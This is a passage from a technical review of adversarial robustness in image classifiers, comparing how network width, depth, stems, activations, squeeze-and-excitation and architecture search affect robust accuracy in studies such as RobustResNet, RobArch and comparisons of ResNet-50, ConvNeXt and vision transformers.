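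In a plain network without shortcuts, each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and ReLU never stretches it. Multiplying these factors gives an upper bound on L. If the weights of layer j are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ_j, and the layer connects h_{j−1} units to h_j units, the expected bound is

$$L(f) \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

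Hanxun Huang and colleagues conclude that wider and deeper networks are less stable, but the bound grows with width only if σ stays fixed. He initialisation, a common way to set the starting weights of ReLU networks, uses σ = √(2/h), so a layer with h inputs and h outputs contributes 2√h × √(2/h) = 2√2, or about 2.8, at any width. Over 34 layers the product exceeds 10¹⁵, so the bound is too loose to distinguish real networks. Training also changes the weights, by an amount the formula doesn't give.

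Under the formula, narrowing all the layers of a stage to 40 percent of their width multiplies each of their factors by √0.4, or about 0.63, whether that stage is the last or an earlier one.

Shortcuts also change how depth affects the Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states that the constant of a residual block is at most 1 plus the constant of its inner branch. Fifteen blocks whose branches each have a constant of 0.1 therefore have a combined constant of at most 1.1¹⁵, or about 4.2. If each branch has a constant of 1, the limit is 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The effect of depth therefore depends heavily on the branch constants that training produces.

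The measurements are more informative than the bound. Hanxun Huang and colleagues ran PGD-20 on each test image, divided the change in the network's output by the change in the image, and averaged the results. They also measured perturbation stability. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines this as the share of images whose predicted class an attack cannot change, whether or not that class is correct. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its predicted class is both correct and stable.

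Shrinking the last stage lowered the measured Lipschitz constant of the whole network and raised stability. Narrowing the first stage made that stage's outputs steadier but did not help the network as a whole. Narrowing the second stage lowered the overall constant, but clean accuracy, stability and robustness also fell. A lower Lipschitz constant is therefore not enough for robustness, because the network also needs the capacity to learn the attacked images. Hanxun Huang and colleagues conjecture that the last stage affects the constant most because it is closest to the output. This is plausible, but they proposed it after finding the pattern.

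### The RobustScaling rule

Shihua Huang and colleagues searched a larger space. Using TRADES on CIFAR-10, they trained 343 networks with different depths, with 2 to 11 blocks in each stage, and 512 with different widths, with a width factor of 4 to 20 in each stage.

Neither total depth nor total width had a strong rank correlation with robustness. At any given amount of computation, robust accuracy varied considerably with the distribution of blocks and channels across stages. The most robust networks had most of their blocks split evenly between the first two stages, while the least robust had more of theirs in the last. The best widths were largest in the second stage and small in the last.

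Shihua Huang and colleagues averaged the proportions of the top-ranked networks to get a rule of 2:2:1 for the numbers of blocks and 2:2.5:1 for the widening factors. The rule agrees with the earlier finding about the last stage and comes from networks trained with a different loss.

They then asked how much of a fixed computational budget should go to depth and how much to width. With D for the total number of blocks and W for the sum of the three widening factors, they defined depth's share as

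$$r = \frac{D}{D+W}$$

Robustness rose with this share until about 0.7 and then fell quickly. The full rule, RobustScaling, therefore sets the ratio of total depth to total width at 7:3, keeps the proportions between stages, and enlarges the whole network until it reaches the target computation.

The smallest network in the series has a target of 5 billion operations. If its last stage has 7 blocks, the depth rule gives 14-14-7, or 35 blocks in total, and the 7:3 ratio of depth to width gives a total width of 15. Dividing 15 in the proportions 2:2.5:1 gives 5.5, 6.8 and 2.7, which become 5, 7 and 3 as whole numbers. Depth's share of the combined depth and width is then 35/(35 + 15) = 0.7, compared with 0.29 for WRN-28-10, which has 12 blocks and a total width of 30.

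With ordinary two-convolution blocks, this small network performs about 32 percent of its multiplications in the first stage, 62 percent in the second and 6 percent in the last. WRN-28-10 performs about a third in each. So the rule makes the network deeper and narrower, and also moves most of the computation to the middle stage.

The 7:3 ratio has no meaning outside this family of networks, because it compares numbers of blocks with widening factors. If a factor of 1 stood for 32, 64 and 128 channels instead of 16, 32 and 64, the same small network would have a total width of 7.5 and a share of 0.82. Anyone applying the rule to another design has to convert the widths first.

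Hanxun Huang and colleagues had found no benefit from combining their depth and width settings, which seems to conflict with this result. But they kept the first two stages at a factor of 10 in every combination, so depth's share never rose above 0.47, and they did not test the deep, narrow networks that Shihua Huang and colleagues found to be best.

With ordinary blocks, the smallest scaled network was more robust than WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters and needs about eight times the computation. Shihua Huang and colleagues estimate that scaling alone adds about 2.5 points under AutoAttack, the new block alone adds about 3, and the two together add a little more than 3.5. The gains overlap, so adding them up would overstate the finished design's improvement.

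### RobustResNets compared with standard networks

The final networks, RobustResNet-A1 to A4, combine the scaling rule with the redesigned block. Shihua Huang and colleagues compared each with a wide residual network that needs similar computation. The results below are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with TRADES.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
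|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.20 | 84.62 | 51.66 |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.11 | 85.46 | 54.42 |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.60 | 84.93 | 51.97 |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 | 10.8 | 85.80 | 55.49 |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 85.22 | 52.63 |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9 | 19.9 | 86.79 | 55.84 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 38.8 | 85.51 | 52.80 |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 | 39.4 | 87.10 | 56.29 |

The gains range from 2.8 to 3.5 points, about ten times the standard deviation between runs. A2 and A3 use slightly more computation than the networks they are compared with, but that can't account for much of the gain, because going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 multiplies the computation by more than seven and adds only 1.1 points. Even the smallest RobustResNet therefore beats the largest standard network. On CIFAR-100 the gains are smaller, at 1.5 to 2.9 points.

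A more serious concern is that Shihua Huang and colleagues fixed the TRADES coefficient at 6 for every network, whereas Wu and colleagues found that wider networks need a larger one. In their 34-layer networks with widening factors of 1, 5 and 10, accuracy under PGD was highest with coefficients of 9, 12 and 18 respectively. For WRN-34-10, raising the coefficient from 6 to 18 increased accuracy under PGD from 54.18 to 56.43 percent. Accuracy rose less under stronger attacks, by 1.38 points under FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, and by 0.55 points under CW.

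A fixed coefficient may therefore handicap the wide baselines more than the narrow RobustResNets, which could account for about one point of the roughly 3-point gap. The RobustResNets lead by about 5 to 7 points under CW with standard adversarial training, but this does little to remove the doubt, because Wu and colleagues' wide network gained most from stronger regularisation with that same loss, rising from 50.12 to 55.78 percent under PGD. The RobustResNets might also improve with tuning. Training both kinds of network at several coefficients would show how much of the gap remains.

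Networks with equal FLOPs can also take different amounts of time to train. On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, Wu and colleagues needed 12 hours to train WRN-34-1 and 32 hours to train WRN-34-10, although the wider network needs about a hundred times as many operations. A processor can compute many channels at once, but it must finish one layer before starting the next. RobustResNet-A1 has nearly three times as many blocks as WRN-28-10, and each block has a chain of small convolutions between two others, so it probably trains more slowly than its operation count suggests. Shihua Huang and colleagues report parameters and FLOPs but no training times.

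### What theory says about width, depth and initialisation

Theoretical work on these questions mostly studies fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. For such networks, Wu and colleagues derived a bound on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input that grows with the square root of width times depth. Consistent with this bound, the predictions of wide residual networks in their experiments became easier to change as width increased. At a coefficient of 6, perturbation stability fell from 69.3 percent at a width factor of 1 to 67.3 percent at a factor of 10. Robust accuracy still rose from 47.8 to 54.2 percent, because clean accuracy rose from 76.3 to 84.9 percent.

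Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, set out to reconcile the claim that width harms robustness with other results that say robust networks must be large. They measure how much the output changes, on average, when the input moves by a random amount within a small ball. A larger value means a less robust network. Their main results assume "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. With He initialisation, for a network with L layers, m units per layer, d inputs and o outputs, the bound is, up to a constant,

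$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3 m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

As the network gets wider, the bound's square-root term at first grows faster than its exponential term shrinks, so the bound gets worse. It peaks at m = L³/2, which is 500 units for ten layers, and then falls towards a constant. Zhu and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in networks with 2 to 10 layers trained on handwritten digits. For 34 layers, the peak would be at almost 20,000 units, whereas the widest layers of WRN-34-10 have 640 channels. Channels are not the same as units, and the bound ignores constants, but taken literally, it would put practical networks in the range where extra width hurts.

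The effect of depth depends on the initialisation. With He initialisation, the bound gets worse as layers are added. LeCun initialisation gives each weight half the variance, which multiplies the bound by a further (1/√2)^(L−2), or 1/16 for ten layers, so depth appears to help. But ReLU then halves the signal's energy at every layer, which makes deep networks hard to train. The class scores also shrink along with their sensitivity, so a smaller change in output does not necessarily make the predicted class harder to change.

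Zhu and colleagues' bound is tighter than the earlier ones from Wu and colleagues and from Hanxun Huang and colleagues. When converted to the same measure, both earlier bounds keep growing with the square root of width, and the latter also grows exponentially with depth. The results don't contradict each other, because an upper bound only limits how large the damage can be. The newer bound shows that width does less damage in very wide networks than the older ones allowed. Outside lazy training, Zhu and colleagues could analyse only two-layer networks early in training, where width helped.

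None of this predicts the RobustScaling rule. With He initialisation, the theory predicts that depth reduces robustness, but Shihua Huang and colleagues found deep, narrow networks best at equal computation. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) concludes instead that shallower, wider networks tend to be more robust, but its evidence comes from small fully connected networks and handwritten digits. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) cites a conjecture that also favours width in shallow networks: a network with one hidden layer that fits its training data exactly must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it is extremely wide.

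The theory and the experiments also compare different things. Zhu and colleagues change depth while holding width fixed, so their deeper networks are larger, whereas RobustScaling removes channels to compensate for extra depth. Zhu and colleagues' measure averages over random changes, but an attacker looks for the worst one. Their networks have no shortcuts and no batch normalisation, a technique that reduces the influence of the starting weights. Every hidden layer in their networks has the same width, so the theory can't address how to divide channels between stages. Shihua Huang and colleagues present their ratios as experimental findings and leave the theoretical explanation to others.

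## Do the same design rules hold on ImageNet, and how do transformers compare?

The RobustScaling rule comes from three-stage networks and 32-by-32-pixel images. ImageNet images at their usual size have 49 times as many pixels, and residual networks for them usually have four stages, so designers can't apply the rule's proportions directly.

### RobArch: one change at a time on ResNet-50

In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet. They started from ResNet-50, a standard network of bottleneck blocks that has about 26 million parameters in total, and changed one component at a time. Most variants stayed near that size, but a few, such as those with larger filters, had many more parameters.

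To make so many runs practical, they used a fast form of adversarial training that makes each attacked image with a single FGSM step and lasts only 15 epochs. They compared the variants under a ten-step PGD attack (PGD-10) with a budget of 4/255. They then retrained the finished designs with slower, standard adversarial training and tested them with AutoAttack at the same budget.

ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages. The best of the 36 depth settings had 5, 8, 13 and 1, and it raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 30.43 to 33.33 percent. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 finding that a short last stage helps. The change adds almost no parameters, because each block in the last stage has about 4.5 million weights, and removing two frees enough for 13 extra blocks in the earlier stages. A network with 3, 22 and 16 blocks and no fourth stage came within 0.1 points of the best setting,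 so the exact depths matter less than keeping the last stage short.

Settings that helped individually did not always help together. Splitting the 3-by-3 convolutions into two groups added 1.7 points, a slower growth in width from stage to stage added 1.6, and a milder bottleneck in the first two stages added 0.8. All three together added only 0.6. Replacing ReLU with the smooth function SiLU helped when done only in the main blocks or only inside squeeze-and-excitation. Doing both gave 38.24 percent accuracy, compared with 39.48 percent for changing the main blocks alone. Peng and colleagues therefore built their final network step by step and kept a change only if it improved the network they already had.

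The result, RobArch-S, reached 44.14 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, 9.18 points above ResNet-50's 34.96 percent. Clean accuracy rose from 63.87 to 70.17 percent. An intermediate network with the new depth, width, stem and squeeze-and-excitation, but still with ReLU, reached 41.44 percent under AutoAttack. Switching to SiLU and removing one normalisation layer per block added the remaining 2.7 points.

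RobArch-S has about as many parameters as ResNet-50 but uses more computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists 6.3 billion operations per image for RobArch-S and 4.1 billion for ResNet-50. The extra computation can't explain the whole gain, because RobArch-S also beats ResNet-101, which uses 7.9 billion operations and has 45 million parameters. ResNet-101 reaches only 39.78 percent under AutoAttack in Peng and colleagues' later comparison, 4.4 points below RobArch-S.

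The fast training method is a weakness of the one-factor tests. When Peng and colleagues shrank the stem's filter from 7-by-7 to 5-by-5, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to 0.09 percent because the network had overfitted to FGSM. ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, scored 10.5 percent, although it is among the most robust networks of its size after more suitable training. A bad score in these tests may therefore reflect the training method more than the design. Peng and colleagues also trained ResNet-50, the intermediate network and RobArch-S with both methods. The three networks ranked in the same order and the gains were similar, but checking three networks doesn't validate every individual test.

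### The width-depth range and the first layer

In a second paper, presented at the British Machine Vision Conference, the team condensed its findings into a few rules and tested them on CIFAR as well. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, describe the shape of a network with n stages by a width-depth ratio:

$$\text{width-depth ratio} = \Big(\frac{W_1}{D_1} + \frac{W_2}{D_2} + \dots + \frac{W_{n-1}}{D_{n-1}}\Big) \Big/ (n-1)$$

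Here D_i is the number of blocks in stage i and W_i is the number of channels in its 3-by-3 convolutions. The formula leaves out the last stage because shrinking it improves robustness anyway. For ResNet-50, the ratio is (64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6)/3 = 32. Peng and colleagues sampled networks with three to six stages and found that robustness generally rose as the ratio fell, until training became unstable near zero. At every attack budget, the most robust tenth of the networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. Like RobustScaling, this rule favours deep, narrow networks, but it applies to any number of stages.

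Whether the redesigned ResNet-50 follows the rule depends on how its channels are counted. It has 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks with stated widths of 36, 72, 140 and 270, which gives a ratio of 9. Bottleneck blocks with those widths would have fewer than 10 million parameters in total, not the reported 26 million. The total matches if each width is that of one of two groups, as in RobArch-S. The full widths are then twice as large and the ratio is 18, still well below ResNet-50's but outside the recommended range.

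Another rule concerns the stem. ResNet-50's stem slides a 7-by-7 filter across the image in steps of two pixels, then halves the resolution again by keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max-pooling). Transformers and ConvNeXt instead cut the image into separate patches and convert each into a list of numbers. Giving ResNet-50 a stem with separate 4-by-4 patches raised its accuracy under PGD-10 slightly, from 30.59 to 31.68 percent. Increasing the overlap between patches raised it further, to 32.41, 32.83 and 33.20 percent. This suggests that overlap helps, although a smaller step also preserves more detail for the next layer. Keeping the 7-by-7 convolution but replacing the max-pooling with a downsampling step in the first block gave 33.08 percent.

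The remaining rules are to add squeeze-and-excitation and replace ReLU with SiLU. The next table shows the effect of applying all the rules cumulatively to ResNet-50 with fast adversarial training. Peng and colleagues trained each version three times, and the standard deviation under PGD-10 was at most 0.31 points.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | PGD-10 at 4/255 (%) |
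|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.7 | 56.05 | 30.59 |
| + new depth and width | 25.8 | 57.85 | 33.87 |
| + new convolutional stem | 25.9 | 58.00 | 34.90 |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2 | 60.22 | 36.43 |
| + SiLU | 26.2 | 62.02 | 39.65 |

With stronger training and AutoAttack, the gains vary greatly with the dataset and the training method.

| Dataset and network | Training | Original, AutoAttack (%) | Redesigned, AutoAttack (%) | Gain (points) |
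|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial | 34.96 | 44.14 | 9.18 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | Standard adversarial | 39.78 | 46.26 | 6.48 |
| ImageNet, WRN-101-2 | Standard adversarial | 42.00 | 48.94 | 6.94 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial | 49.97 | 50.94 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | TRADES | 49.91 | 51.23 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | MART | 47.17 | 49.19 | 2.02 |
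| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Standard adversarial | 48.45 | 51.96 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 51.79 | 52.10 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | MART | 50.30 | 50.81 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | Standard adversarial | 50.19 | 52.13 | 1.94 |

The second paper's three ImageNet results are identical to those of RobArch-S, RobArch-M and RobArch-L, so they do not replicate the first paper's findings. The new evidence comes from CIFAR, where the gains are much smaller, ranging from 0.2 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 with the same three training methods. Peng and colleagues summarise the CIFAR gains as 1 to 3 points, but WRN-28-10 gains much less with TRADES and MART.

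The TRADES result can also be compared with Shihua Huang and colleagues' RobustResNet-A1. Their WRN-28-10 baseline scored 51.66 percent under AutoAttack, almost the same as Peng and colleagues' 51.79. RobustResNet-A1 reached 54.42 percent with 19 million parameters, while Peng and colleagues' redesign reached 52.10 with about 37 million. The two teams' training runs differ in detail, but their baselines are so close that these differences probably don't explain the two-point gap. At least with TRADES on CIFAR-10, the rules tuned on ImageNet look weaker than the ones tuned on CIFAR-10.

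### Why the studies disagree about squeeze-and-excitation

Peng and colleagues found that plain squeeze-and-excitation helped, whereas Shihua Huang and colleagues saw a clear gain only when they added an extra skip connection. The two groups' experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Shihua Huang and colleagues | Peng and colleagues, one-factor tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main images | CIFAR, 32 by 32 pixels | ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels |
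| Starting network | Wide residual network, three stages | ResNet-50, four stages |
| Training loss | TRADES | Cross-entropy on attacked images |
| Training attack | Ten PGD steps | One FGSM step |
| Training length | 100 epochs | 15 epochs |
| Position of squeeze-and-excitation | End of the block | After the 3-by-3 convolution |

Peng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the reduction ratio r, which determines how far squeeze-and-excitation compresses the channel averages before it computes the weights. With 256 channels, r = 4 leaves 64 inner units and r = 16 leaves 16. They used r = 4 and state that the other team tested only r = 16. To check this, they varied r in WRN-22-10 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training. AutoAttack accuracy was 48.38 percent without squeeze-and-excitation, 49.13 with r = 4, 48.89 with r = 16, 48.20 with r = 32 and 47.44 with r = 64.

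The ratio matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. At r = 16, the add-on gained half a point here, but it lost half a point under the CW attack in Shihua Huang and colleagues' large bottleneck network. Their version with the extra skip also did slightly better after they cut the added parameters from 31 million to 8 million, which implies a ratio about four times as high. If strong compression were the main problem, that change should have made the results worse, so their conjecture about suppressed channels fits better.

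Position doesn't explain the difference either, because Shihua Huang and colleagues also saw a small drop in performance with the add-on directly after the 3-by-3 convolution. The remaining possible explanations are the loss function, the size of the network and the length of training. After fifteen epochs of training with FGSM, a ResNet-50 reaches only 56 percent clean accuracy, so on ImageNet a component may help mainly by making the network learn faster. Squeeze-and-excitation raised clean accuracy by about 2 points in the same tests, which fits this guess. Peng and colleagues call the extra skip unnecessary, but their ImageNet ablation covers only the form without it. Training both forms on ImageNet with several attack steps would directly test whether the skip helps.

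### Why they disagree about smooth activations

The two teams agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Shihua Huang and colleagues found that smooth activation functions helped with long training, provided that weight decay was not applied to batch normalisation's scale and shift. Peng and colleagues regard that exemption as the correct way to train. They still disagree about whether smooth functions help with ordinary, shorter training.

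The strength of the training attack may account for much of this. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single PGD step. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 26.41 to 35.51 percent. However, the baseline ReLU network for RobArch-S reached 34.96 percent after training with three steps, so a stronger training attack provides most of the gain that GELU did. Shihua Huang and colleagues, who trained with ten steps on CIFAR-10, found no general advantage for smooth activation functions under their basic recipe.

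This pattern supports the explanation by Cihang Xie's team that smooth functions give better gradients for generating attacks during training, since poor gradients should matter most when the attack takes only one step. But the papers being compared used different learning rates and other settings, and smooth functions still seem to help somewhat with three steps. Using SiLU and removing the normalisation layer together added 2.7 points to RobArch-S, while removing the layer had added only 0.4 points under fast training.

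The ImageNet results fit Yu and colleagues' curvature explanation less well. SiLU was less robust than GELU and ReLU in their CIFAR-10 tests, but it came first in the RobArch tests on ImageNet, with 34.07 percent accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 33.12 for GELU and 30.43 for ReLU. The best curvature must therefore depend on the dataset or the training recipe.

### ResNet-50 against a transformer of the same size

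A vision transformer typically cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. Its self-attention layers then combine each token with all the others, using weights that the network computes for each image. A convolution, by contrast, combines only neighbouring positions and always uses the same filter.

Early studies reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, but some compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer more than three times its size. Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million. They trained both for 100 epochs on images attacked with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

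| Network, ImageNet | Activation | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

DeiT-S was 9 points more robust than the standard ResNet-50, but this lead disappeared when both networks used GELU, the transformer's activation function.

The two networks were not trained identically, though. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser and heavy data augmentation, which distorts, mixes and pastes together training pictures. ResNet-50 used ordinary gradient descent with momentum and none of these augmentations. With ResNet-50's recipe, DeiT-S lost 8.4 points under PGD-100, and with AdamW, ResNet-50's training collapsed. Even DeiT-S reached only about 4 percent robust accuracy under a five-step PGD attack until Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation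 gradually over the first ten epochs. They therefore compared the networks using a recipe that suited each. This is a reasonable test of what each can achieve, but not of how they would compare under a common recipe.

Differences in augmentation can also look like effects of design. In a separate experiment without adversarial training, Bai and colleagues pasted adversarial patches of texture onto the images. DeiT-S classified 47.7 percent correctly and ResNet-50 19.7 percent. ResNet-50 reached 52.4 percent after they trained it with two of the transformer's augmentations.

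### Separating design from pretraining and augmentation

Singh and colleagues came closer to a common recipe by training three kinds of network on ImageNet with the same two-step attack and a budget of 4/255. ConvNeXt-T is a residual network with several features borrowed from transformers. ViT-S is a plain vision transformer. The isotropic ConvNeXt-S lies between the two, because it works on a fixed grid of tokens like a transformer but uses convolutions instead of attention. All three normally start by cutting the image into patches, so Singh and colleagues also built versions with a short stack of overlapping convolutions as the stem, which adds fewer than a million parameters.

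They first trained each network for 50 epochs from random weights with only random cropping. They then made three cumulative changes: starting from a network trained on clean ImageNet images, adding heavy augmentation, and extending adversarial training to 300 epochs. The first four columns show accuracy under AutoAttack at the L-infinity budget used in training. The last column shows the final networks' accuracy under L2 attacks of radius 2, which were not used in training.

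| Network and stem | Basic (%) | + pretraining (%) | + augmentation (%) | + 300 epochs (%) | L2, final network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patches | 37.1 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 48.6 | 38.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutions | 37.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 48.4 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, patches | 31.7 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 44.2 | 36.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutions | 33.5 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 45.9 | 49.2 |
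| ViT-S, patches | 31.8 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 |
| ViT-S, convolutions | 34.4 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 48.1 | 50.4 |

Training choices changed every network's score by 11 to 14 points, far more than the stem did. Pretraining on ImageNet alone added at least 4 points to each network, and pretraining on a larger dataset brought no further benefit. Heavy augmentation added about 5 points to ConvNeXt-T but almost nothing to ViT-S in 50 epochs. ConvNeXt training with heavy augmentation also failed when it started from random weights rather than pretrained ones. Comparing designs under a single training recipe can therefore favour whichever network the recipe suits.

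The basic column gives the clearest estimate of the stem's effect. The later columns slightly favour the convolutional versions, because Singh and colleagues trained those networks for another 100 epochs on clean images to fit the new stem. From random weights, the convolutional stem added 0.5 points to ConvNeXt-T (only about 25 of the 5,000 test images), 1.8 to the isotropic network and 2.6 to ViT-S. The results agree with Peng and colleagues' preference for convolutional stems, but the benefit within the training budget is modest for a network that is otherwise convolutional.

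Under identical training and with the same kind of stem, ConvNeXt-T was more robust than ViT-S in every comparison except one after pretraining, where ViT-S led by 2.1 points with a convolutional stem. In the final networks, ConvNeXt-T led by 4.6 points with patch stems but only 1.4 with convolutional stems, which suggests that much of the transformer's deficit came from its patch stem rather than from attention. ConvNeXt-T has about 6 million more parameters, while ViT-S uses slightly more computation.

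Much of the 9-point gain that RobArch-S got from redesigning ResNet-50 for robustness was also available by switching to ConvNeXt-T, a newer network designed for clean accuracy. An earlier team had trained ConvNeXt-T with a one-step attack and light augmentation and reached 44.40 percent, compared with 44.12 for RobArch-S in Singh and colleagues' evaluation. ConvNeXt-T also needed fewer operations, 4.5 billion instead of 6.3 billion.

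### Robustness to attacks outside the training budget

The stem matters far more for attacks that were not used in training. When networks were trained from random weights, the convolutional stem raised accuracy under L2 attacks from 28.9 to 40.2 percent in ConvNeXt-T and from 20.8 to 40.0 percent in the isotropic network, but only from 35.5 to 39.2 percent in ViT-S. Singh and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Training choices can also improve one kind of robustness while reducing the other. Heavy augmentation made the patch-based ConvNeXt-T 4.9 points more robust to attacks within the perturbation budget used in training, but 4.3 points less robust to L2 attacks.

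The tie between ResNet-50 and the small transformer in the 2021 comparison does not hold under L2 attacks. When Singh and colleagues retested the two networks, their L-infinity results were still close, at 35.54 and 36.56 percent, but under L2 attacks ResNet-50 scored 18.16 percent and the transformer 41.40 percent.

However, such a result does not require attention, since the earlier team's ConvNeXt-T reached 45.32 percent under the same L2 attacks without it. RobArch-S reached 39.88 percent, while a ResNet-50 trained with the same number of attack steps reached 18.88 percent. The low figure seems to reflect a weakness specific to ResNet-50, and design changes can remove most of that weakness without heavy augmentation or pretraining.

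Among larger networks, neither convolutional networks nor transformers are more robust to every attack. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B each had a convolutional stem, nearly 90 million parameters and 250 epochs of the same training. Under L-infinity attacks, ConvNeXt-B reached 56.14 percent accuracy and ViT-B reached 54.66. ViT-B led by 56.30 to 49.12 percent under L2 attacks and by almost 9 points under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the pixel changes.

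Theory offers one way in which adversarial training could cancel the benefit of attention. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse a network with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. In their artificial data, one patch of each image carries a signal μ that identifies the class, and the other patches contain only noise. When the budget τ is small compared with the signal's strength, attention learns to pick out the informative patch. At moderate budgets, the attacks cancel this learning, the attention weights stay almost equal, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. In both cases, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the amount of training data, the error under attack is at most

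$$\exp\!\Big(-C\, d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,\big(1 - \tau/\lVert\mu\rVert\big)^2\Big)$$

where d is the number of values per patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. If τ is half the signal's strength, the exponent shrinks to a quarter of its value without an attack. The network can still classify well with uniform attention, but it learns more slowly and needs a stronger signal. Real transformers have many attention layers and trainable layers between them, and the analysis includes no convolutional network, so it does not predict which family should be more robust on ImageNet.

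## Does automated architecture search find more robust networks?

Researchers chose the designs in the previous sections by hand, usually by changing one component at a time and adversarially training the result. Neural architecture search automates this choice. Several teams have adapted it to look for robust networks, and each reports a network that beats its baselines. When other researchers retrain these networks and the baselines under the same conditions, the gains shrink considerably, and in one case reverse.

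### How a search works

Most search methods design a small module, called a cell, and stack copies of it to build a network. A cell is a graph whose nodes hold image representations. Each edge applies an operation such as a convolution, a pooling step, a skip connection or "zero", which removes the edge.

The allowed operations and connections define the search space, which grows quickly as more are added. In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) considered only two operations: a skip connection and a separable convolution, which filters each channel separately before mixing the channels. Each of a cell's 14 edges could have either operation, both or neither, which gives 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, possible cells.

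Adversarially training every candidate would take far too long, so a search trains one large network, the supernet, that contains them all. Guo and colleagues sampled a different candidate at each training step and updated only the weights it used. Later searches mostly follow DARTS, a method that keeps every operation on every edge and blends their outputs:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in O} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o' \in O} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\; o(x)$$

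Here O is the set of operations and α_o is an adjustable score for operation o. If three operations have scores of 2, 1 and 0, they supply 67, 24 and 9 percent of the edge's output. The search uses half of the training images to adjust the weights and the other half to adjust the scores. At the end, it keeps only the highest-scoring operation on each edge. In this example, it would discard operations that supplied a third of the output, so the final network may behave quite differently from the supernet.

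The researchers then build a larger network from the chosen cell, adversarially train it from new weights, and compare its robust accuracy with that of other networks. The searches differ mainly in how they judge robustness before this final training.

### What RobNet, RACL and AdvRush optimise

Guo and colleagues measured robustness directly in their search for networks they called RobNets. They trained the supernet on PGD images, sampled 1,000 candidates, and adversarially fine-tuned each for three epochs. The candidates averaged 50.3 percent accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, but many scored far lower. A linear classifier, given only the list of operations in a cell, separated the 300 best candidates from the 300 worst with 98.7 percent accuracy. Almost all its weights were positive, so adding almost any operation made a cell more likely to belong to the robust group.

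Guo and colleagues conclude that dense connections improve robustness. But each extra convolution also adds parameters and computation, so density and size rise together in this experiment. Another of their results partly separates the two, since among small and medium-sized cells, those with a larger share of their convolutions between consecutive nodes were more robust.

They then let every cell in the network be different, which made the search space far too large to sample in the same way. To discard weak candidates early, they compared how each cell transforms a clean image and its attacked version. For each version, they multiplied every input channel of the cell by every output channel and averaged the products over all positions, which gave one matrix. In 50 sampled networks, a large difference between the two matrices in the later cells was associated with a large gap between clean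 and robust accuracy. The filter is imperfect because the gap can also be small when clean accuracy is low. The search still produced their most robust network, RobNet-free.

RACL, from Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, replaces measured robustness with a limit on the Lipschitz constant. Each operation has its own constant λ_o, which is 0 for zero, 1 for a skip connection, and the largest singular value of the weights for a convolution. With β as the weight of each edge, the constant of the whole network satisfies

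$$\lambda \le C \prod_{k} \prod_{j} \sum_{i<j} \beta^{(i,j)} \sum_{o \in O} \alpha_o^{(i,j)} \lambda_o$$

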